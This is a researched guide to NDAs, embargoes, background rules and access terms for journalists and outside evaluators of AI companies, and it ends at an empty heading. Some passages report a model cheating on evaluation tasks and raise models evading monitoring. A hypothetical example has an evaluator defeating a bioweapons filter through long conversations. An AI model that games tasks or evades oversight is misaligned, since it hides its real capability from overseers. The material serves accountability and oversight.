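# Non-disclosure agreements and access rules for journalists and outside reviewers of AI companies

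## What non-disclosure agreements and access terms are

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which someone promises not to reveal specified information. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often ask outsiders to sign one before showing them an office, an unreleased product or the evidence behind a safety claim. The NDA is usually one of the access terms, which are all the conditions a company sets for letting an outsider in. These terms cover what the outsider may examine, for how long and with which tools, what they must keep secret, and how freely they may publish.

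The term NDA covers very different agreements. In *Reception Desk NDAs* (2011), a post on his blog AVC, the investor Fred Wilson complained that Google, LinkedIn and Facebook made visitors sign an NDA at the front desk. Visitors got no copy, no chance to call a lawyer and no lounge where they could hold the meeting without signing. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a "standard NDA". A visitor to Google in 2011 probably learned little worth hiding and had no plan to publish it. METR received sensitive information about the model, including incidents from inside OpenAI, and meant to publish a report, which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve first.

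### What the clauses do

Common Paper's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement* is a convenient example because the company publishes the text free, with notes on many of the clauses. A committee of dozens of attorneys wrote it for businesses that are considering working together. "Mutual" means that each side protects the other's information, whereas the NDAs that employers give their staff protect only the employer's.

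Information counts as confidential under this form if the company labels it so, or if its nature and the circumstances should make that clear. Common Paper defends the second test as a way to keep conversations easy, but it leaves the signer unsure what is covered. Common Paper also supplies an edit that removes this test, so that only labelled material counts. The definition includes the existence and status of the parties' discussions, so a signer may not even say that talks are going on. METR's staff follow a strict version of this rule. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) describes giving each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. They also avoid confirming that METR has no access to a model, since ruling out one model narrows down which others it might have access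 to.

*Beyond Trade Secrecy* (Hrdy and Seaman, 2024) explains that non-disclosure agreements typically forbid the signer to use the information as well as to pass it on. Common Paper's form allows use only for a purpose that the parties write on the cover page, and the default purpose is deciding whether to do business together. A reporter who signed with that default would have no right to base an article on what she learned. The signer may share the information with colleagues and advisers who need it and who owe the same secrecy, but is responsible if they break it.

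Then come the exceptions. The form releases information that is public through no fault of the signer, that the signer already had, that came properly from someone else, or that the signer worked out independently. The catch is that the signer must be able to demonstrate this, which makes dated notes from before the meeting worth keeping. A separate clause permits whatever disclosure a law, a regulator or a court order requires. The signer must warn the company first where the law allows, so that the company can ask for confidential treatment. (Some statutes also override NDAs, whatever the wording.)

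An NDA can set two periods, which people confuse: how long the parties will exchange protected information, and how long the signer must keep it confidential. Ending the agreement early does not shorten the second. In Common Paper's benchmark of NDAs, 74% set a fixed confidentiality period, most often two years, and 26% make it perpetual. Under the form's default wording, trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. The company may also demand in writing that the signer return or destroy the material, which can include a journalist's recordings or an evaluator's test transcripts, with some allowance for backups and legal record-keeping.

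If the signer breaks the agreement, the company can sue for money and ask a court for an injunction, which is an order to stop. The form does not specify how much the signer would owe for a breach. An injunction is arguably the bigger threat to anyone who publishes, because it can stop an article or report from appearing.

Individuals tend to get worse terms than businesses do. Hrdy and Seaman coded 446 confidentiality agreements between US employers and their workers, and found that 93% had no time limit and nearly 40% listed no exclusions, not even for public information. About 79% provided for injunctions, and 48% let the employer recover its lawyers' fees. The agreements came from federal trade secret lawsuits, and employers who sue may well write harsher contracts than others do. But an individual who signs without a lawyer will probably get terms closer to these than to Common Paper's.

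### Embargoes, background, non-disparagement and approval

Several other arrangements get called NDAs in casual talk, and each restricts something different.

An embargo is an agreement to receive information early and publish nothing before a set time. In *Never sign an NDA to get a briefing*, the analyst Bernoff writes that the games company Scopely asked him to sign an NDA but dropped the request once its press staff saw that he was closer to media than to a user. He writes that a request to keep quiet until October 1 would have been an embargo. Journalists and analysts often accept embargoes because they know they will get to write, which an NDA does not assure.

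A conversation is on background when the listener may use a statement but may not attribute it to a named person. An engineer might explain on background why a launch was delayed, and the reporter would then credit "a person familiar with the decision". Off the record usually means that the reporter may not publish the remarks at all. OccupySF's *I went inside OpenAI's secretive San Francisco headquarters* describes the unmarked building and the lobby, although the technology journalist who wrote it was there for an off-the-record seminar.

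A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise a company, even when the criticism reveals nothing confidential. For example, a reviewer bound by such a clause would break it by calling a phone slow, even if the phone was already on public sale. The best-known case in AI is OpenAI's exit agreement, which barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced.

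Publication approval is a company's contractual right to approve or block an outsider's text before it appears. For its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review. It also told readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. Approval often leads to redaction, the removal of information from a text, with or without a notice that something is missing. Some assessments allow a silent exit, meaning a participant can leave without the public learning that it took part.

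A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits or account bans.

A single form can mix these promises with others that have nothing to do with secrecy. According to Business Insider's *If you visit Hulu's New York City offices you have to sign*, a Mozilla executive found that the office's sign-in form barred visitors for one year from encouraging Hulu employees to leave. That restriction might not have held up in court.

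### Why companies ask almost everyone

Trade secret law explains much of this. A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. US federal law, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), makes "reasonable measures" part of the definition, so an owner who did not take them has no trade secret, however valuable the information. There is no register of trade secrets. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) explains in its guide to the subject that the owner has to prove in court that the information qualifies.

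An NDA helps a company prove that it took reasonable measures to protect a secret. A process shown to a partner under a confidentiality agreement still counts as secret. If the company shows it to someone who owes no duty of confidentiality, an opponent in a later lawsuit can argue that the company never guarded it. Hrdy and Seaman add that signing an NDA puts the recipient on notice and establishes the duty that the company would accuse the recipient of breaching in court. The NDA also gives the company a contract claim to fall back on if the judge finds no trade secret. IP-Watch's *Trade Secrets* (2015) reported that many high-technology companies had simply relied on NDAs and network security, and that courts accepted both as evidence of reasonable measures.

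The forms are also very cheap. WIPO notes that once a company has paid for a set of standard contracts, its own staff can often adapt them. Envoy, which sells visitor sign-in software, promises in *The anatomy of NDAs* to process a guest's paperwork in seconds. In *Why You Should Be Worried About Tech's Love Affair With NDAs*, the journalist Roberts (2019) found that companies faced no penalty for requesting even outlandish terms and little chance of a court challenge. Companies therefore have reason to request an NDA even when they don't need one, since it delays a visitor by only a few seconds and going without one might lead to a lawsuit.

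This explains the habit but does not fully justify it. The law requires reasonable steps, which WIPO says almost never means the strictest ones available. Written agreements alone may not be enough, either. WIPO's guide gives the hypothetical example of a tennis racket maker that puts generic confidentiality clauses in every employment contract but leaves its secret machine in an open part of the plant, where staff from all departments can study it. The guide concludes that the company would likely fail to meet the reasonable-steps requirement.

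Wilson objected more bluntly that News Corp, Time Warner and Goldman Sachs presumably had secrets too, yet never asked him to sign anything at the door. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2019), in *Doorway NDA*, advises companies to keep visitors in an open zone away from anything sensitive, and to use an NDA only for those who must go further. He attributes nine tenths or more of an NDA's value to the ritual, because signing on paper in ink makes a visitor take the matter seriously. If he is right, a form that people tap through on a tablet loses most of that value. Shira Ovide of the New York Times, quoted in Techdirt's *There's a Growing Backlash Against Tech's Infamous Secrecy. Why Now?*, called NDAs for routine office visits an "exercise of power".

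### How common the practice is

NDAs predate the AI industry. The Columbia Journalism Review traced newspaper mentions of them to maritime law in the 1940s and then to technology firms such as IBM. Roberts reported in Fortune in 2019 that Google, Apple and Amazon expected every low-level employee and contractor to sign one, as well as vendors and visitors. Ovide's On Tech newsletter *An obsession with secrets* (2021) described more unusual NDAs, including some with religious leaders who had worked with Facebook on online worship.

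Hrdy and Seaman cite an estimate by Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2021) that about 57% of US employees were definitely or probably under an NDA in 2017, with another 8.5% unsure. A survey by Penn State University and the campaign group Lift Our Voices, reported in Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025), put the share at about 45%. The lower figure does not necessarily mean a decline, because the earlier one includes people who thought they had only probably signed. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that a majority of private-sector employers in the United States use NDAs or non-disparagement agreements. None of these sources gives a share for visitors, reporters or evaluators.

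The Upjohn article offers a rare measurement of what NDAs hide. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied millions of reviews on Glassdoor, a site where workers rate their employers, before and after California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped firms from using NDAs to conceal illegal conduct. Average ratings fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%, so the public record had made the workplaces look better than they were. The Glassdoor data can't show whether NDAs make AI products and safety reports look better to a similar degree.

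### Three kinds of outsider and what they need to see

Journalists need access to people and documents more than to products. They need to check a spokesperson's statements against records and the accounts of current and former employees, and to publish when the story is ready. An NDA that defines confidential information vaguely is awkward for them even when the company means well, because it can cover something they would have found out anyway.

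Product reviewers need the version that customers will get and enough time to find its faults. They often depend on early access, which is the use of a product or model before its public release. The company chooses who gets early access and can also require them to keep quiet about what they see. Ovide reported that Amazon required people who tested its body-scanning technology to reveal nothing about the experience. Testers on those terms can help Amazon improve the product, but they can't share what they learned with buyers.

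Safety evaluators need the most access. An outside evaluator is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that tests its models or checks its safety claims. An embedded assessor does this from inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. Developers also want these evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards.

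For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. It also gave METR a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which a model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. An evaluator who saw only final scores could not have told cheating from real success. METR also wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot establish whether future models have merely learned to evade a company's monitoring. Checking that would take deep access to internal systems.

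This kind of access affects what evaluators say elsewhere. METR asks its staff to base any comment about an AI company only on public information and to avoid sweeping remarks, such as a claim that no company has a model close to doing some task. An evaluator's silence on such a point is therefore weak evidence either way.

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free access to their models. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. These models were already public, so METR could test them without the companies' involvement.

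## Deciding what a company may reasonably keep secret

Trade secret law covers almost any valuable information that a company guards, including things the public has good reason to want, so it doesn't determine what a company ought to keep from a reporter or an evaluator. Disclosure and secrecy often harm different people, so before negotiating terms, an outsider can sort the information she expects to learn by whom each would harm.

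Anyone judging a company's claim to secrecy can ask whether partial disclosure would be enough. The company could publish a summary or paraphrase that gives the finding without the sensitive detail. It could withhold information only until a product launches or a flaw is fixed. Or it could show everything to a confidential reader, such as a regulator or an evaluator under an NDA, who then tells the public the overall conclusion.

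The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of very large AI models to publish safety documents, but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Embarrassment is not a permitted ground, but companies will be tempted to label embarrassing facts as trade secrets because the category is so broad.

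### The classes of information

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's output. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so a leak could hurt the public as well as the company. Leaked passwords and access keys could do similar harm. Outsiders lose very little when a company keeps all of these secret, since an evaluator can study the model on the company's machines. But they need to know how well the company guards the weights. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote for the state's governor, found it unclear whether leading developers used protections such as insider threat detection. A company can describe its protections in general terms and let a reviewer who has agreed to confidentiality test that description.

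Training methods are harder to sort. They cost a lot to develop, and rivals who learn them can copy them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they reveal about training data, but secrecy makes it harder for researchers and auditors to assess how the data affects safety. For example, they can't tell whether it includes images of child abuse or material that someone planted to corrupt the model. *The California Report* suggests publishing whatever competitors already know, which informs everyone else at little commercial cost.

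In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) examine models that companies use for their own research and engineering. They propose that companies publish high-level summaries of their computing use instead of raw figures. They also propose that companies tell auditors and regulators how their models are related, and tell the public after a short delay. They distinguish the methods that shape a model's general behaviour from specific safeguards, such as the filters that catch misuse. Publishing the general methods will usually not reveal a way around them.

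Hazardous technical detail is anything that would directly help someone do harm, such as a prompt that defeats a safeguard or the steps for making a pathogen. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that in biology it can even include an evaluator's test questions and answer key. But a prompt that breaks one company's model may break many others, so a company that tells nobody about the flaw leaves its rivals' users exposed. *The California Report* recommends giving the details first to those who can fix the problem. It treats general facts about a risk as safe to publish, especially if other models have already shown the same risk.

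Plans for unreleased products are easier to judge. A leaked price or launch date helps rivals, and the public will learn both soon anyway, so an embargo is enough. That reasoning no longer holds once the company uses an unreleased model internally, because a model that writes training code can cause trouble before any customer sees it. Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before release, including a large jump in its hacking abilities, so a company can evidently describe what an unreleased model does without ruining the launch.

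Personal data belongs to people who may never have agreed to an outside review, such as users whose conversations appear in the logs. The evaluator can usually report a count and leave out the transcripts. *The California Report* says privacy is not a concern for most of the disclosures it recommends, except for some that involve internal training data or detailed usage records. A company that cites privacy to hide a failure rate therefore probably has a weak argument. Journalists may also make an exception for an executive's decision to launch a faulty product, which is not private in the way that a user's conversation is.

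Safety test results should normally come out. Disclosure mostly threatens the company's reputation, while customers and the public bear the cost of not knowing. Charnock and colleagues name four disclosures that they think bring large benefits for little burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones
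- what safeguards it has
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

A company could answer all four without publishing an exploit. It may reasonably keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model on them and inflate its later scores.

Facts about an incident are most useful early, because other companies may have the same fault and people at risk may need a warning within hours. An early account of the cause can easily be wrong, so it makes sense to release the facts first and the explanation later. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Reports to the Office are exempt from public records requests, so the public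 may learn little from them. The state's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves out many near misses. For instance, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

Companies have the weakest case for secrecy when it comes to the access terms themselves. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that companies sometimes don't name the evaluators they used. They accept that the exact scope of an audit may need to stay private. But readers can't interpret a result without knowing who did the work, when, why and how. *The California Report* adds that the public should know whether the developer paid the evaluator or limited what the evaluator could disclose. It is hard to see who this would harm. METR revealed nothing about the model when it told readers that OpenAI could block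 some of its conclusions.

### The arguments for and against confidentiality

The best argument for confidentiality is that it makes deep access possible. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic would have been foolish to allow this if Rein could have posted each vulnerability online as he found it. Brundage and colleagues note that criminals and governments already misuse AI systems, which gives companies reason to publish less about their defences.

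Competition affects safety as well as profit. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed that it had moved a large amount of computing power to internal research, its rivals might speed up their own research.

Evaluators mostly work by invitation, and a company that expects bad publicity may stop inviting them. It may also avoid examining its own practices too closely, so that it has nothing bad to disclose. Charnock and colleagues suggest that promising to keep a review confidential can make companies more open with the reviewer.

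Supporters of disclosure can accept much of this and still want a lot more published. The danger of misuse is a reason to hide Rein's methods, but it doesn't justify hiding that they worked. Secrecy may also protect less than companies hope. *The California Report* draws on computer security to argue that hiding flaws won't keep AI systems safe, and that coordinated disclosure can make them safer.

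A more serious problem with the publicity argument is that the public has little reason to believe good news if companies admit outsiders only on condition that bad results stay private. Charnock and colleagues add that California and New York will require some disclosures about internal safeguards anyway, so companies can't avoid all scrutiny by refusing to take part.

The case for disclosure is that the public bears much of the risk and can't check what companies tell it. Developers know what safety problems came up in training and how their models did on internal tests, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that much of this never becomes public. *The California Report* cites a 2024 transparency index on which major developers averaged 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use.

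*The California Report* also describes industries that had knowledge outsiders lacked and publicly cast doubt on it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers forecast global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly called such forecasts speculative.

Those companies went well beyond keeping secrets, and their conduct doesn't show that AI companies are behaving the same way. But the AI case is worse in one respect, because outsiders can't study a model that a company uses only internally unless the company allows it. Outside scientists linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s without any company's files, because they could study smokers.

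Defenders of confidentiality can reply that publication doesn't solve the checking problem either, because a company could publish a long report on its internal models that understates the risks, and readers would have no way to tell. Charnock and colleagues concede this about their own proposal, although they think companies have only weak incentives to mislead. Brundage and colleagues add that many of the details take an expert to interpret. Both points favour giving an examiner deep confidential access over publishing more documents, but the examiner helps the public only if she can publish conclusions the company dislikes.

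On balance, the arguments for secrecy are strong for technical details but weak for conclusions. Only the publicity argument would justify hiding a bad conclusion, and companies have an obvious interest in making that argument.

### Financial audits and air-accident investigations

Two older arrangements combine confidential access with a public conclusion. In a financial audit, a company pays an outside accounting firm to examine its books. The firm publishes an opinion on the accounts and keeps the underlying records private. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, makes a listed company's audit committee directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the auditor. According to *Audit committee responsibilities*, a guide from PwC, one of the largest audit firms, the committee also resolves disagreements between managers and the auditor over financial reporting.

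A listed company can't simply hide a bad audit opinion, because it must file audited accounts every year, though it can look for a friendlier auditor next time. If managers refuse to hand over evidence, the auditor can say so in the opinion or decline to give one. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to follow this practice and draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

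Auditors have a mixed record. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what goes wrong when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. After Enron, the United States set up a board to inspect and discipline auditors.

Companies have much less control over air-accident investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. It gets its authority from law and its money from public funds, so the airline neither appoints nor pays it. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them (NTSB, 2024).

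The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 employees and relies on companies for expertise. The NTSB's *The Party System* sets out the terms on which companies take part in investigations. An aircraft manufacturer, for instance, can send technical staff but no lawyers. The manufacturer's staff check the factual reports for accuracy but take no part in the analysis or the writing. The manufacturer may propose its own findings on the cause, which the NTSB puts in the public file.

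About a month after an accident, the NTSB publishes a preliminary report that contains only facts. Later it releases a file of interview transcripts, lab reports and other evidence. The final report, often published one to two years after the accident, gives the probable cause. The board's five members vote on that finding, and no company can veto it.

The NTSB withholds some information but can release other facts early. NTSB's *Media Resources* explains that the law bars the agency from releasing cockpit audio, so it publishes a written transcript, and that it never names the people involved. ABC7 Los Angeles' *NTSB to release readout from cockpit voice recorder* (2026) reports that, after a crash involving an Amazon Air cargo plane killed five people, the agency was preparing to release information from the recorder while it still expected to interview the two pilots.

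Even trade secrets have limited protection. The version of the statute in ICAO's *United States SIP practices* lets the National Transportation Safety Board reveal them to the public to protect health and safety, after giving the companies concerned notice and a chance to comment. The newer text in the U.S. Code's *Title 49, §1114* also covers other confidential information.

The comparison with AI fails in several places, most importantly in who controls access. The NTSB's party form describes taking part in an investigation as a privilege, and the agency can remove a company that leaks. An AI company decides for itself which evaluators to admit, and it can decline to invite one back. A plane crash is also hard to hide, whereas only the company may know that its model misbehaved on an internal server.

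Auditors and crash investigators also work to settled methods, but Brundage and colleagues find no generally accepted criteria for auditing advanced AI, so a "pass" has no fixed meaning. They propose graded levels of assurance to help. An audit's conclusions could be out of date within weeks as companies update their systems, and a report that took two years would probably describe a model that customers no longer use. Accounting rules also treat a client as a threat to independence when it provides around 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Because there are few leading AI companies, a specialist AI auditor might struggle to keep each client below that level.

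Publishing the details can also be more dangerous in AI than in aviation. Knowing why a plane crashed seldom enables a reader to bring down another, but anyone with an account could try a published jailbreak within minutes. AI reports will therefore need more redaction than the NTSB's.

Companies and evaluators could adopt some of this by contract, without any new law. A company could agree to correct factual errors and point out secrets, but leave the analysis to the evaluator and have its objections published alongside the findings. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which the company's board would get the full report and the public would get a summary that the auditor attests is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

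### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator is testing an unreleased model under an NDA. The company uses a filter that should block help with biological weapons, but the evaluator gets past it in 30 of 100 attempts. Staff explain that the filter stops checking once a conversation reaches a certain length. The company added this limit to save money, and an engineer warned against it. The logs show that four customers have already got past the same filter on a model now on sale.

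| Fact | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts | Publish, after a short notice period | People rely on the filter, and the number gives an attacker no method |
| The filter ignores long conversations | Delay until the company fixes it | Anyone could exploit this immediately |
| The prompts that worked | Withhold from the public | The company needs them, as do other developers whose models may share the flaw |
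| The filter's code | Withhold | It would help attackers and rivals, and readers don't need it |
| A cost-saving change caused the gap | Publish | It bears on how the company weighs safety against money |
| An engineer gave a warning | Paraphrase as "staff had raised the problem" | The warning matters, and the engineer's name doesn't |
| Four customers got past the filter | Publish the number and withhold the transcripts | The number shows real-world use without exposing anyone |
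| The new model's name and launch date | Delay until launch | Early release helps only competitors |
| The company could edit or block the report | Publish | Readers need it to judge everything else |

The company will probably want to keep the whole explanation for the failure secret. Publishing the technical cause would be dangerous until someone repairs the filter. But the decision to save money is only embarrassing, and the evaluator can report it without mentioning conversation length. Before signing, she should agree with the company on what she can report, because a broad NDA would cover both facts.

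Any delay needs an end date, or a company that never repairs the filter would never have to let her publish the cause. The flaw also affects a model already on sale, so she should be able to publish the failure rate before the new model launches. A few weeks' notice would give the company time to act. California's law probably wouldn't treat the flaw as a critical safety incident if nobody has been hurt, so whether outsiders ever hear of it would depend on the contract.

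Paraphrase can also hide the wrong details. "The filter showed some limitations in extended interactions" is accurate, but it omits how often the filter failed and hints at the weakness. "The filter failed in 30 of 100 attempts, after a change that the company made to save money" is much more informative for readers and less useful to an attacker.

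## Agreeing terms for press visits, interviews and briefings

A reporter may first see the company's terms on a tablet at the front desk, five minutes before her interview, while an evaluator can spend weeks negotiating a contract before testing a model. The reporter also has less bargaining power, because the company usually wants coverage but rarely needs hers.

Reporters got information more easily when the technology industry was small. The veteran technology reporter John Markoff told Adrienne LaFrance, for Nieman Reports' *Access, Accountability Reporting and Silicon Valley* (2016), about a hobbyist club of the early 1980s where people from rival computer companies shared corporate secrets in front of him. The journalist Brian Merchant, in CJR's *Tech journalism's 'on background' scourge* (2019), dates the change to Steve Jobs's return to Apple in the 1990s. Jobs let only selected executives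 speak, and only to selected outlets. Apple still got plenty of coverage, and other companies adopted the same approach.

AI companies can also reach the public without reporters. Everything-PR's *TBPN Explained* (2026) reports that OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily live technology show, in April 2026. OccupySF reposted Thomas Smith's account of visiting OpenAI. Smith tested the company's models in 2021, when he could message a vice-president in the middle of the night and get an immediate answer. By 2026 he found it almost impossible to reach a human there.

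### The invitation

The games company Scopely offered Bernoff a conversation with its product team but wanted it off the record and under an NDA, "so that all parties can speak freely". An on-the-record interview might follow, but Bernoff would have given up the right to write about the first conversation without any promise of material he could print.

He also worried that, with his signature, the company could threaten to sue over anything he later wrote about the game, even if he had revealed nothing. He thought he would probably win, but he would have to pay for lawyers, and Scopely could afford more of them.

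When Bernoff was an analyst at the research firm Forrester, his standard reply to companies that asked him to sign an NDA was that he couldn't sign personally and the legal department would need a few weeks to review it. He writes that the companies backed down every time, though he admits that he sometimes lost a briefing because of his stance on NDAs. A freelancer has no legal department to cite and may lose more briefings than he did.

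A journalist who declines a non-disclosure agreement can still offer something narrower, such as an embargo or an agreement to keep a single fact off the record. That fact might be the number of customers a product has, which helps her judge everything else she hears.

Some invitations come with gifts. Companies offered LaFrance iPhones and international plane tickets, and HP sent her a bright pink laptop, which she returned. The technology news site The Verge forbids its staff to accept anything of value, including meals, and pays for all their travel. Under its *Ethics Statement*, staff also can't let companies see interview questions in advance or require certain content in a story. Smaller newsrooms may struggle to afford the travel rule, but the rules on questions and content require no spending, though following them may occasionally mean losing an interview.

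These terms are best settled by email before travelling, because they are harder to refuse later. A reporter might write, "I'm coming as a journalist, and everything is on the record unless we agree otherwise first. I don't sign NDAs, but I'm happy to follow reasonable rules about photographs."

### The reception desk

LaFrance didn't sign the standard NDA on her first visit to Facebook's office in Washington. Mitchell, the lawyer who advises companies against these forms, also tried to refuse one at a company in San Francisco in 2019. The front desk staff, who had apparently never seen a visitor refuse, phoned someone, got permission and printed him a badge. The company's lawyers then had him brought back to the tablet with the NDA, and he accepted it.

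Mitchell gave in and signed the form because three clients were waiting for him inside, at a free legal clinic the company was hosting. He was one of the volunteers, and he expected the clients to go home without advice if he didn't get in. The tablet had "agree" already selected. He noticed several legal deficiencies in the company's favour but didn't mention them. If a lawyer signs a form he knows is defective, a reporter with an executive waiting upstairs will probably sign it too.

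A journalist asked to sign a non-disclosure form can ask the press officer to waive it, which is easier if she has already refused it by email. She can also cross out clauses if the form is on paper, or suggest meeting in the lobby or a café. If they meet in a café, she won't see the office, but the interview may be just as good. If she does sign, she should keep a copy and tell her editor before writing anything.

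A ban on photographs is much less of a burden than an NDA. At OpenAI in May 2026, staff told Smith not to photograph anything but left him fairly free to wander before an off-the-record seminar. He could therefore describe the building vividly, including the player piano, the trays of toothbrushes in the bathrooms and a pamphlet he suspected ChatGPT had written. Nobody censored his article, but it leaves out what OpenAI taught in the seminar, so readers learned little about the company's work.

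An NDA can prevent visitors from even describing what they saw. Tow Center's *Critical Reporting and Its Challenges* notes that details from visits to technology campuses "languish under nondisclosure agreements".

### The interview

The two sides in an interview may have different assumptions about attribution. After LaFrance finished talking to a product manager at Apple, a spokesman told her the conversation was on background. "Everyone knows this is how we do things," he said. She hadn't agreed to that and rejected the idea.

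A reporter can prevent most of these disputes by stating at the start, with the recorder running, that the interview is on the record. An engineer who wants different terms for one answer can then ask before giving it. If the company bans recording, the reporter loses her best evidence in any argument over a quotation. She can propose that both sides record, or bring a colleague to take notes. If the company refuses both, she has to decide whether the interview is still worth doing.

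The company also controls how long an interview lasts. In October 2026 Vanity Fair published an interview in which its editorial director, Mark Guiducci, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a young woman who had died after confiding in a ChatGPT-based chatbot. Guiducci asked whether such conversations could help researchers understand people in crisis. An OpenAI publicist interrupted to say that two minutes remained and asked to move on to the company's future. Altman said he could stay a little longer and answered that he doubted OpenAI should give users' private conversations to researchers without the users' consent.

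Everything-PR's *OpenAI Publicist Interrupts Altman* (2026), written for the public relations trade, reports OpenAI's explanation that the interview was running long. The company also said it had asked to schedule more time after Altman addressed the topic. That may be true, and the incident doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to suppress the question. But the public could judge the explanation only because Vanity Fair had video of the exchange. Under a recording ban, people would have had to rely on the editor's and the publicist's accounts.

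Reporters often save the hardest question for last, in case it ends the interview. That is risky when a publicist is timing the interview, so it may be better to ask it around the middle.

### Background briefings and embargoes

Background arrangements exist to protect people who would suffer for speaking. An engineer who reveals a problem might lose her job if the reporter names her, but a spokesperson faces no such danger because the company pays her to talk. Merchant nevertheless wrote in 2019 that all his conversations that year with representatives of the five biggest technology companies were on background.

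Merchant's experience with Tesla shows how speaking only on background affects an article. A scholar had told him it was misleading to advertise cars as having "full self-driving hardware" when drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel. Tesla's press staff would respond only on background. They disparaged the scholar, offered Merchant a test drive and told him that salespeople explained the distinction to customers, but they wouldn't let him quote that. He put some of the conversation in his article and came to regret it. Months later, Tesla quietly changed the marketing. Since no named person had defended the old wording, nobody at the company had to explain the change.

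Companies can also brief many reporters on background at once. *The Scourge of “On Background” in Silicon Valley* (2020), by The Markup's editor-in-chief Julia Angwin, says that Apple and Google released most of their early plans for a COVID-19 contact-tracing app through background calls and press releases. The Associated Press tells its reporters to "object vigorously" to group briefings on background and to try to get them on the record.

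The Markup, Angwin's newsroom, went further. It refused all background comment from company officials and required spokespeople to attach their names to statements. If a company wouldn't comply, The Markup printed no comment from it. One spokesman spent about 15 minutes trying to talk a reporter out of the policy, shouted at her and asked for her editor.

The policy sometimes got better answers. Google first told The Markup, on background, that a YouTube video about peptides "does not violate our policies". After the reporter said he would name the spokesman, Google sent a fuller statement describing its rules on steroids and harmful substances. Google's decision on the video was the same, but readers could now compare it with the rules. This is only one case, and The Markup chose one that made its policy look good.

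The Verge changed its background policy in November 2021. Pam (2021), in *Updating The Verge’s background policy*, reproduces the opening of the announcement, in which editor-in-chief Nilay Patel complained that big companies treated background as a default or even a condition of reporting. Some also insisted that reporters paraphrase. Tsai (2021), in *On “On Background”*, quotes one of Patel's sillier examples, a publicist who emailed a link to the company's website "on background".

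The site's rules for people speaking in an official capacity are unusually specific:

- They are on the record by default, and must give a reason each time they want something else.
- Background requires a request and a reporter's explicit acceptance. Writing "on background" at the top of an email achieves nothing.
- A reporter may call a publicist "company spokesperson" but never "a source familiar".
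- Reporters will not accept "background not for attribution", which the site regards as off the record under another name.
- Off-the-record talks need a specific reason, and the reporter may still use the information if she can source it elsewhere.

The policy allows exceptions, since it expects officials to be on the record in "almost every single case", and it does not apply to confidential sources. Merchant makes the same distinction, and would still let an engineer or a policymaker speak on background for their own protection.

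Refusing a company's terms hurts an outlet more when other outlets accept them. Merchant points out that when one outlet refuses, another that needs the web traffic will accept. If The Verge refuses, a company may still want to reach its many readers, but a reporter at a small site who refuses could miss the announcement and see a competitor publish it with the anonymous quotes.

Embargoes are easier to accept, and The Verge agrees to them so that its staff can test products before release. Bernoff notes that embargoes usually rest on spoken promises, which writers seldom break because nobody would trust them again. A reporter should still confirm the details by email, including the exact hour and time zone and a statement that the embargo lapses if the news comes out elsewhere. She should also ask whether she may show the material to outside experts before the embargo ends. If she can't,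 she will have to publish the company's claims without an independent opinion or publish late.

Some AI companies ask for more than an embargo. When OpenAI invited Willison (2025) and four other developers to preview GPT-5, he had to sign both an NDA and a video release.

### The follow-up

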